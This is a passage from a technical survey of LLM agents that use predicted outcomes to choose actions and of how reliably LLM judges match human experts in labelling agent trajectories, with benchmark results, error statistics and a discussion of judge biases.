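The WebDreamer experiments did not show whether predictions help through their content or only by giving the judge more text. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) separated these explanations by keeping the agent and judge fixed and changing only the note, the text that accompanies each action in the judge's prompt.

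They took 1,590 decisions from 267 ALFWorld games. To get a mixture of good and awkward situations, they let a planning program play each game but replaced a quarter of its moves after the first with random ones. Each decision had four candidate actions in random order: the planner's choice, two other possible actions, and one that could not take effect at that moment, such as taking an object from a cabinet the agent had left. For each action, the planner computed

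$$Q^*(s,a) = 1 + \text{length of the shortest plan after taking } a \text{ in state } s.$$

An action was correct if no other candidate had a lower $Q^*$. Choosing at random gave about 26% accuracy.

Chen and Chen tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In the main experiment, the same model wrote the predictions and rated each action from 1 to 9. The program used the expected rating, explained in the previous section. The table shows accuracy without a note and, below it, the change in percentage points with each kind of note.

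| Note | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic sentence, as long as the prediction | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own predictions, shuffled among the actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome, with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True outcomes, shuffled among the actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
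| True outcome, with newly visible objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

True outcomes improved the judges' choices and shuffled or swapped ones made them worse, so the judges were clearly using the notes. Ignoring the notes therefore cannot explain why the models' own predictions changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points, with all three changes within the range of chance.

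Even when shown the true outcomes, Llama chose wrongly in 21% of decisions, and the larger models in 6–7%. Some of these errors came from missing information rather than poor judgment. The planner knew where every object was, but the judge learned only what one action would reveal, so the judge sometimes had to guess where to look next.

### Why executability mattered most

In one of Llama's decisions, a wrong prediction raised the score of a useless action above that of the correct one. The agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It was standing at a container called garbagecan 1, where it could see the CD. Without notes, the judge gave the correct action, taking the CD, a score of 7.34, and gave "go to garbagecan 1" 6.82. Going to garbagecan 1 was useless because the agent was already there, and the environment would have returned "Nothing happens." But Llama predicted that the agent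 would arrive and see the CD, which raised the useless action's score to 7.47. With the true outcome, the score fell to 5.04.

The models made mistakes about whether an action could take effect. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not, including every move to the place where the agent already stood. Qwen predicted success for 25% of them and Gemma for 27%, although Gemma was also wrong about 98% of the moves to the agent's current location.

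All three models were poor at predicting which objects an action would reveal. Chen and Chen measured the overlap between predicted and real objects with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and found values of only 0.16 to 0.18. But these errors hardly affected the choices. In a statistical analysis of the decisions, correctly predicting whether an action could be executed was associated with correct choices for all three models, while correctly predicting objects was only weakly associated with them, and only for Llama. When Llama predicted executability correctly for all four candidates, its predictions improved accuracy by 10.7 points. When any model got executability wrong for even one candidate, its predictions lowered accuracy on average.

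The larger models predicted executability much better but gained nothing, because the predictions gave their judges little new information. Without notes, Qwen chose an impossible action in only 3.7% of decisions and Gemma in 2.6%, so avoiding every such choice could have added at most 3.7 and 2.6 points. The predictions also correctly identified the impossible action in 80–84% of the decisions in which the judge already ranked it last, but in only 62% of the others, where the judge needed them more.

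Knowledge from outside the judge did help. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it used Qwen's predictions, but Llama's optimistic predictions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5. Using the real environment to correct each model's own predictions, but only on whether the action could be executed, added 5.2 points for Llama and just over 2 for the others.

For the larger models, most of the benefit of true outcomes came from revealing objects the agent could not yet see. In 572 decisions, the best action was to visit or open a place the agent had not yet seen. A model can guess that a watch might be in a drawer, but it can't know until the agent opens the drawer. True outcomes raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own predictions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

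### A different result over whole tasks

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps each. The agent now proposed its own actions, and the judge scored up to four of them at each step.

| How the agent chose its action | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own first choice, without a judge | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Judge without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Judge with the purpose of each action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
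| Judge with recalled observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Judge with the model's own predictions, shuffled | 76.1% | Not tested |
| Judge with the model's own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Judge with true outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen's predictions raised its success rate by 9.0 percentage points (12 games) over the judge without notes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 14.2 points. Its predictions helped as much as true outcomes, with which it solved two fewer games. Gemma gained 6.0 points from its predictions, but only because the judge without notes had made it worse. With predictions, it did about as well as when it took its first choice.

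The recalled observations contain no predictions. Each note repeats what the agent last saw at an action's destination, or records that the agent has not been there yet. These notes recovered 6.0 of the 9.0 points for Qwen. In the single decisions, the same kind of note had not helped any model.

Both results can hold because the judge had less history to search in the single decisions, which came early in the games, at step 3 in the median case. Over a whole game the history grows, and a bare action such as "go to shelf 7" does not show that the agent has already searched shelf 7. A prediction that repeats what was on the shelf puts that information next to the action. With predictions, the share of Qwen's moves that returned to a place it had already visited fell from 39% to 32%, and the average game length fell from 17.3 steps to 13.7.

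The predictions also contained useful guesses. When Qwen followed a prediction that the object it needed was in a place it had not visited, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without predictions. Two thirds of these guesses were wrong, but the agent usually lost only a step or so before it saw the real contents and moved on. In one game, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without predictions, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again and failed. With predictions, it searched a wider variety of places and finished in 16 steps. It found the watch in a drawer, although it had not predicted it there.

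Shuffling Qwen's predictions among the actions lowered success by 14.2 points. The benefit therefore depended on matching each prediction to its own action, not just on having more text.

Chen and Chen conclude that a model's own prediction mainly repeats information the model already has. Their evidence is consistent with this, although they did not directly vary the length of the history. The prompts also included only the last ten steps, so a recalled observation may sometimes have restored information that was no longer in the prompt.

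The study covers one text environment with fixed rules (ALFWorld), models of up to 31 billion parameters, and predictions one step ahead. Each complete game ran with a single random seed. Larger models might behave differently, and so might agents on the web, where pages are richer and less predictable. Most mistakes in ALFWorld also do little harm, whereas mistakenly clicking "Buy now" in an online shop can spend real money.

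### When better predictions lead to better choices

*Web Agents with World Models* contains an early comparison of agents with and without predictions. The agent used GPT-4o-mini on 200 WebArena tasks.

| What the judge received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Current page and action only | 18.0% |
| Prediction from GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 17.5% |
| Prediction of the whole next page, from a trained world model | 14.5% |
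| Description of what would change, from a trained world model | 22.0% |

As in the later ALFWorld results, prompted predictions from the agent's own model did not help. But the full system solved eight more tasks than the version without prediction, a difference of about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent. Training the judge made even less difference. Agents solved 12.7% of tasks with a prompted GPT-4o-mini as judge and 13.5% with a small Llama model trained to estimate how far along a task was.

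More accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better choices. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved a world model by letting it look up earlier real outcomes. With Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9%. Yet an agent that read these predictions solved 24.6% of tasks, compared with 23.9% without a world model. An agent based on the stronger GPT-5.4-mini solved fewer tasks with the predictions (43.3%) than without them (49.3%).

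Withholding doubtful predictions helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues computed a confidence from the probability of each token in the prediction,

$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right),$$

and showed the agent only predictions above a minimum $q$. The success rates rose to 26.1% and 50.8%. However, token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a vague prediction can be very predictable. Letting the agent decide when to ask for a prediction has its own problem, because many agents rarely ask even when it would help, according to *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026).

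A world model's errors matter when they affect the facts that decide between the actions. A wrong price for a drive can change the choice, while a wrong number of customer reviews does not. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared world models by their total error and by their error on the features relevant to the decision. Total error correlated only weakly with planning success (−0.25), while error on the relevant features correlated strongly (−0.84). Two models whose total errors differed by 1% could have success rates of 97% and 37%.

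*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) turns this idea into a training method. The world model describes the result of one action. A language model is then given that description and two real pages, one that the action led to and one that a different action led to, and must pick the page the described action led to. It isn't given the task or the action, so the description must include what distinguishes the two pages. The world model is rewarded when the language model picks correctly.

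After training on such comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote descriptions that identified the right page 80.8% of the time. Descriptions from a prompted GPT-4o did so 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, a GPT-4o agent that ranked five actions solved 21.8% of tasks without predictions and 28.5% with the trained model's predictions.

That comparison has no placebo, so some of the gain could come from the extra text. Another experiment in the same study suggests that the content of the predictions matters. A small Qwen2.5 model chose the better of two web actions 77.6% of the time without predictions. Predictions from an existing world model lowered this to 75.6%, and predictions from the new one raised it to 80.1%. These results are compatible with those of Chen and Chen, since a separately trained world model can contain information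 about websites that the judge lacks.

### Training an agent on predicted outcomes

An agent can also use predictions during training and do without them afterwards. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, from November 2026, introduces such a method, WM-PPO. It extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a critic learns to estimate the agent's chance of success. At each training step:

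1. The agent proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success after each prediction.
4. Training makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely. The average of the estimates also helps train the critic.

A false prediction could teach the agent a bad habit, so the method keeps checking these preferences against reality. For each training task, the program plays one full attempt, then returns to randomly chosen steps and tries different actions from there. It groups the resulting pairs of actions by the gap between their estimated values. For each group, it computes the average gain $g$ from following the critic's preference, counting +1 if only the preferred action led to success, −1 if only the other did, and 0 if the results were the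 same. With $n$ pairs in a group, the weight of its comparisons in training is

$$w = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}\right)\right),$$

or zero if there are fewer than 20 pairs. Suppose a group has 100 pairs, the preferred action won 5 and lost 3, and the other 92 were ties. Then $g = 0.02$ and the weight is about 0.29. With 12 wins and 4 losses, $g = 0.08$ and the comparisons get full weight.

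One of the school science tasks in ScienceWorld was to select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Selecting "air" satisfied the first condition but made the second impossible. The trained critics scored the predicted result of selecting air at 0.03 to 0.34, and the predicted result of going to the hallway instead at 0.54 to 0.80. When the agent actually continued the task, it succeeded in none of 24 attempts after selecting air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

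With roughly the same number of real training steps, WM-PPO solved 87.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 52.9% of ScienceWorld tasks, while ordinary PPO solved 63.5% and 39.3%. Part of the gain came from returning to earlier steps and trying other actions, since a version that did this without using the predictions reached 78.5% on ALFWorld and 40.8% on ScienceWorld. The world model also had to be updated as the agent changed. A single run with a fixed world model reached only 76.3% and 38.7%. WM-PPO took 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, but the trained agent runs without the world model or the critic.

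### Checks for an agent that uses predictions

**Executability is best tested separately.** A program can check whether a button exists and is enabled before the judge scores a click on it. If the click can't take effect, the program can remove it from the candidates, so the judge can't choose it because its predicted outcome looks good. Asking the model to check is less reliable. When Chen and Chen told the models to consider an action's preconditions before predicting its outcome, Llama predicted success for 32% of impossible actions, down from 86%, but it also began to predict failure for a quarter of the possible ones. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for Qwen and fell slightly for the other two models.

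Some preconditions are not visible on the page, such as whether a drive is in stock. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the world model look up such facts in the real environment before it predicts. It may make up to six queries that change nothing, such as reading a file or a customer record. The agent uses these predictions to plan several complete attempts, then carries out the best one. Across three benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks solved by 40 percentage points compared with predicting from a single prompt. The gain was 35 points even when the agent planned only one attempt, so most of it came from planning with correct facts rather than from choosing among attempts. A shopping agent could look up the stock and the delivery cost in the same way without ordering anything.

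Using a second model to predict outcomes helps only if that model has information about the environment that the judge lacks. Qwen's predictions helped Llama but not Gemma, and Llama's predictions hurt both larger models. A designer should therefore test the particular pair rather than assume that a second model will help.

Comparing the predictions with a placebo requires a sample of decisions with known best actions. The judge scores the actions in each decision several times: with no note, with a generic sentence of the same length as a placebo, with the predictions, with the predictions shuffled among the actions and, where possible, with the true outcomes.

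| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Predictions help, but the generic sentence helps as much | The judge benefits from any extra text |
| Predictions do not help, but true outcomes do | The predictions are wrong or add nothing the judge did not know |
| True outcomes do not help either | The judge misuses them, or one step ahead does not settle the choice |
| Shuffled predictions do as well as matched ones | The judge is not linking outcomes to actions |

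Chen and Chen's results for Gemma show why the generic sentence is necessary. When Gemma was given all four actions together and had to pick the best one, its accuracy was 63.6% without notes, 69.2% with its own predictions, and 70.3% with the generic sentence. Without the generic sentence as a comparison, the gain from 63.6% to 69.2% would look like evidence for prediction.

The sample does not have to be huge, because every kind of note can be tested on the same decisions. Suppose that, in 200 decisions, replacing the generic sentence with predictions corrects 16 wrong choices and spoils 6 right ones. The net gain is 10 decisions, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{16+6} \approx 4.7$ decisions. A gain of just over two standard errors is reasonable evidence that the content of the predictions helps.

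The designer should repeat the test on whole tasks and include recalled observations, which helped Qwen on whole tasks but not in single decisions. If recalled observations do as well as predictions, the agent can skip the world model call for most candidates. It would still need the call for "Buy now", because it has not visited the order confirmation before.

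## How well judges agree with human experts about agent behaviour

A planning program could compute the best action in ALFWorld, but no program can do that for most tasks on a website or a phone, so researchers compare judges with human experts instead. Agents attempt a set of tasks, and the experts and the judge each label every trajectory a success or a failure.

A fair comparison gives the judge and the experts the same information. Otherwise, a disagreement might only mean that the expert had seen something the judge had not. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, three experts labeled 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same material as the judge, including its instructions.

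### Counting two kinds of error

A judge can accept a failed attempt, which is a false success, or reject a successful one. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents that have to follow set procedures, gives counts for both. One expert and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged the same 120 attempts:

| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 23 | 10 | 33 |
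| Judge: failure | 4 | 83 | 87 |
| Total | 27 | 93 | 120 |

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the expert's, here $(23+83)/120 = 88.3\%$. Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that the expert confirms, $23/33 = 69.7\%$. Recall is the share of the expert's "success" verdicts that the judge also gives, $23/27 = 85.2\%$.

Some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

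$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if judge and expert handed out their labels at random while keeping the same totals. Here $p_e = \frac{33}{120}\cdot\frac{27}{120} + \frac{87}{120}\cdot\frac{93}{120} = 0.62$, so $\kappa = 0.69$. A judge that always answered "failure" would have an accuracy of 77.5% and a kappa of 0.

An accuracy of 88.3% sounds good, yet 10 of the 33 successes this judge reported were false. The problem grows as successes become rarer. If a share $\pi$ of attempts succeeds, and the judge accepts a share $r$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures, then

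$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $r = 85.2\%$ and $f = 10/93 = 10.8\%$, as in the table, the same judge would produce these results:

| Attempts that succeed | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 89% |
| 22.5% (as measured) | 88% | 70% |
| 5% | 89% | 29% |

The last row has the highest accuracy, but seven out of ten of its reported successes are false. A shopping agent that considers "Buy now" on every product page it opens is in a similar situation, because the purchase is right at most once. The counts are a weak measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because they rest on a single expert, and because the benchmark's developers used the comparison to refine the judge.

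### The first large test on web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six experts reviewed the trajectories and judged whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it went in circles.

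The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The rule-based checks that come with the benchmarks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a lower recall, 55.9%. One rule expected the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that gave it in a full sentence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same pattern for the scripted checks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Every run that the scripts accepted was a real success, but one annotator found 37 successes among the runs they rejected, and another found 35.

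Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen agent 33.3%. But the Qwen agent scored higher under both the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%).

In one case the judge got wrong, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket but stopped without buying it, and the judge reported a purchase. Side effects were even harder to judge correctly. When GPT-4o mini flagged one, the expert agreed only about 7% of the time.

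### Newer judges on the same trajectories

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on 292 of these trajectories. The table also gives F1 for side effects and repetition. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1, side effects | F1, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 34.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 29.3% | 87.5% |
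| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 30.0% | 89.6% |

The smaller sample makes an exact comparison with 2025 impossible, but the change is large. When Opus 5.5 reports a success, it is usually right, but it misses almost half of the successes. Its pattern of errors now resembles that of the rule-based checks. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, came close to Opus 5.5, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 53.3%.

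The low recall comes partly from the judge's cutoff for calling a trajectory successful. Given a random successful trajectory and a random failed one, Opus 5.5 scores the successful one higher 93% of the time. An agent that only compares scores would therefore benefit from the judge's ranking even if the cutoff is too strict.

Some of the missed successes may actually be failures. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 trajectories labeled successful in AgentRewardBench and rejected 8 of them (27%). In one of these, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. If 27% of all the labeled successes were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a recall of only 73%. With a sample of only 30, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 46%.

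Even these judges are still weakest at detecting side effects. With an F1 of around 30%, they miss most of the actions the experts objected to or raise many false alarms. This is the most worrying figure in the table for an agent that can spend money.

### Mobile agents, rankings and training

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 trajectories from 59 Android apps. Of these trajectories, 53% were successful. They combined six judging methods with five models: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

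Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest figure with the simplest method, which shows the judge the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly better with any model, although one used six times as many tokens. Restricting the simple method to the final screenshot lowered the figures by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, because some evidence of success or failure appears only in earlier screenshots.

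Models also differed in which kind of error they made more often. On trajectories that at least four of the five older methods misjudged, judges based on GPT-5 mini rejected 30 successes and accepted 18 failures, while judges based on Qwen rejected 7 successes and accepted 71 failures. A typical Qwen error was to overlook a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot.

To see how such errors affect a leaderboard, Wang, Gu and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each judge. The choice of judge moved some combinations by up to 13 places. The most accurate judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one. Across all 30 judges, the quality of the ranking correlated strongly with accuracy (0.89) but not with precision (0.00). A judge that rejects too much can lower every agent's success rate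 without changing their order, and one that accepts a few more failures may not change it either.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward.

| Reward source | Best success rate of the trained agent | Accuracy of the reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
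| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

Agents trained with less accurate judges performed worse. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges, but the agent did slightly better with GPT-5.2, which was more precise. This would fit the idea that mistaking a failure for a success does more harm than the reverse, because training then rewards the agent for failing. But the evidence is weak, because the gap disappears when the agents are compared on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

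### Hard cases

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judge models on 1,019 trajectories from the web, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, and GPT-5.5 was just behind.

On a subset of 284 hard cases, Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%. Seven in ten of these attempts had failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done as well. The average judge scored 52%. Most of the hard cases are trajectories on which the human annotators initially disagreed, and many are failures that look like completed tasks. The judges' most common error was to label failed attempts as successes, a bias discussed in the next section.

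A majority vote of the top three judges improved on the best single judge by only about one percentage point, because strong judges tend to fail on the same trajectories.

### Judges that inspect the environment

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets judges check an agent's work directly, for example by opening a folder to see whether a file was saved. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, files and databases, and office software. For all but the search tasks, a program replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then examine with tools.

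GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 59.0% when it only read the record and 72.4% when it could use tools to access the environment. With the same access, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64.5% to 77.3%, overtaking Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which scored 75.1%. The gain depended heavily on the task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations but less than 2 on one kind of database task.

Allowing the judges more rounds of inspection helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini improved from 72.4% at low reasoning effort to 76.0% at medium, then fell to 73.8% at high. Many of the judges' errors in this test thus came from missing evidence, which more reasoning cannot supply.

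### Checking one requirement at a time

Judges do better with narrow questions. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether an agent's work met one stated requirement, such as never quoting its hidden instructions. They used 2,458 cases, each pairing a piece of work with a requirement. Of these, 1,615 came from research reports and 843 from records of coding agents. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of met requirements the judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements it marks as unmet.

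| Judge | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best model on each kind of work came within about a point of the human annotators. The coding records are harder partly because they are seven times as long, at 49,400 tokens on average, and their evidence is scattered over many tool calls, failed attempts and repairs.

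The three models' errors overlapped little, on average by 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents, often treating an optional condition as a requirement, but permissive with reports. A model's strictness can therefore depend on the kind of work it judges.

Putting four or five requirements into one call saved money but lowered every tested model's score on the coding records, often by more than ten points. Repeating the same question and taking a majority vote helped, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes.

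Explicit criteria also worked well in *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences. The judge and the human agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 97 of 100 attempts, with a kappa of 0.94. Such results depend on criteria with clear answers. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

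### Whole tasks and single steps

Judging a single step is the task closest to scoring a proposed action, and labels for whole attempts cannot replace labels for individual steps. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), annotators marked 182 good and 164 bad actions by computer-use agents, including bad actions in successful attempts and good ones in failed attempts. They found redundant actions less harmful than wrong ones and much harder to identify reliably. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) has a neutral label for such steps, so that agents are not penalized for exploring before they act.

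Errors are also rarer among steps than among attempts. In a step-level test by Wan and colleagues, about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps were wrong. A judge that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time but catch none of the errors.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the most detailed step-level test. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can attempt only after completing the one before. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. GPT-5.6 models in three sizes answered the same questions at their highest reasoning setting. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

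| Question | Luna (small) | Terra (medium) | Sol (large) | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is it feasible? | 58.9 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 52.8 | 69.2 | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete it? | 93.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The models were good at recognizing a finished subgoal but much worse at judging whether an action can work (feasibility) and whether it helps, the two questions that matter most before the action is taken. Sol scored only 61.9 on feasibility, where a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 46 because 15.3% of the labels were "no".

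Sol became more optimistic with more reasoning, labelling 9.7% of cases infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% at the highest setting. Chen and Chen found similar optimism in ALFWorld, where models often predicted success for actions that could not take effect.

Some of these cases are hard for anyone to decide. A menu option may look absent until someone opens the right submenu, and a code change can add both a feature and a bug. But human annotators agreed with each other far more often than Sol agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

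Sol also had the advantage of seeing what happened after each step, because it read the whole trajectory in one call. A judge of candidate actions doesn't have this information, so Sol's 74.7 for progress probably overstates how well it would rate the same steps in advance.

OSReward provides a little evidence on how well judges use three levels. People graded successful attempts 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the task. GPT-5.5, the best judge, chose the right level 63.5% of the time, with all levels weighted equally. Judges ranked the attempts better than they graded them. These grades describe the quality of successful attempts, so they are only loosely comparable to "success", "on track" and "failure".

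### How far to trust the human labels

Experts disagree too, and the agreement between them limits what a comparison can show.

| Labels | Who labeled | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues, web | One expert, with a second for one agent on WebArena | 89.3% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues, phones | Two to four graduate students | 88.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, requirements | Two independent groups | 90.4% (κ = 0.81) |
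| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, steps | An annotator and a reviewer | κ = 0.85 to 0.99 |

We can estimate how often each annotator is right from the 88.4% rate at which two of them agree. If each errs independently with probability $e$, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, so $2e(1-e) = 0.116$, which gives $e \approx 0.06$. A single graduate student annotator would then be right about 94% of the time, somewhat more often than the best phone judge, at 90.9%. If the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their real error rate is higher.

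Most of the teams settled disagreements by discussion or passed them to another reviewer, so the final labels should be better than any one person's. A single expert can do poorly on hard cases. In the test by Wan and colleagues, a human expert's verdicts on whole attempts had an F1 of 82.2% against the final labels.

In AJ-Bench, the labels for 27 of the 516 trajectories come from a majority vote of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rather than from people. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those models would appear more accurate on these items than it is.

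### From finished attempts to predicted outcomes

A judge that overlooks a requirement such as "nearest" when scoring a finished attempt will probably overlook "cheapest" when scoring a predicted one. With predicted attempts, it will probably also still judge side effects poorly and check one clear requirement against a text well, because these results concern how the judge reads.

These accuracy figures don't apply directly to a judge of proposed actions, because it sees a predicted outcome instead of the actual one. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when it sees what actually happened, and the world model predicts the deciding fact correctly 80% of the time. If a wrong prediction leads to the right verdict only when the judge makes an error that cancels it, the overall accuracy is $0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 = 74\%$.

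Recall alone can hide the fact that a judge lacks the information to detect a fault. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the judge was given only the request and the agent's final reply, and some of the inserted faults left that reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical. Similarly, if a world model's prediction for "Buy now" omits the charge to the saved card, a judge that correctly rejects the action does so by chance.

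Tools help less here than they did in AJ-Bench, because a judge can't inspect an order that does not exist yet.

A designer can measure how well the judge's scores match experts' labels by running candidate actions in a copy of the shop. The judge first scores the predicted outcome of each action. The program then carries out the actions, and experts label the real results without seeing the predictions or the scores. The sample needs to pair harmful actions with similar harmless ones, such as clicking a "Buy now" button that only opens the basket, to show whether the judge can tell them apart.

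Such a sample has to be fairly large if good actions are rare. At a success rate of 5%, the judge from the first table would have to score about 700 candidate actions to accept 100. Precision estimated from those 100 would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

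## Systematic biases and how to test for them

Checking a judge against experts shows how often it is wrong, but accuracy alone does not show whether it is biased, meaning that its errors tend to go in the same direction. Averaging repeated judgments does not remove a bias, because the same error recurs in them.

Four biases matter most for a judge of actions. The judge can favor a candidate for its place in the prompt (position bias), favor longer text (length bias), favor text from its own model or family (self-preference), or pass too many failures (leniency). Zheng and colleagues described the first three in the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text.

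The effect of a judge's biases on the agent's choice depends on whether the judge scores candidate actions one at a time, as in WebDreamer, or compares them in a single prompt.

| Bias | Scored one at a time | Compared in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The candidates have no order | Can decide close choices |
| Length | Raises the score of actions with longer predictions | Same |
| Self-preference | Cancels out if one model wrote all the predictions | Same |
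| Leniency | Lets bad actions pass a minimum score | Hides the fact that every candidate is bad |

### The order of the candidates

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reviews research finding that language models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a prompt best, and that their attention leans toward earlier text. In the paper's own experiment, four judges each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

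*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer 50% of the time. The table shows how far some judges were from 50%.

| Judge | Distance from 50% (percentage points) |
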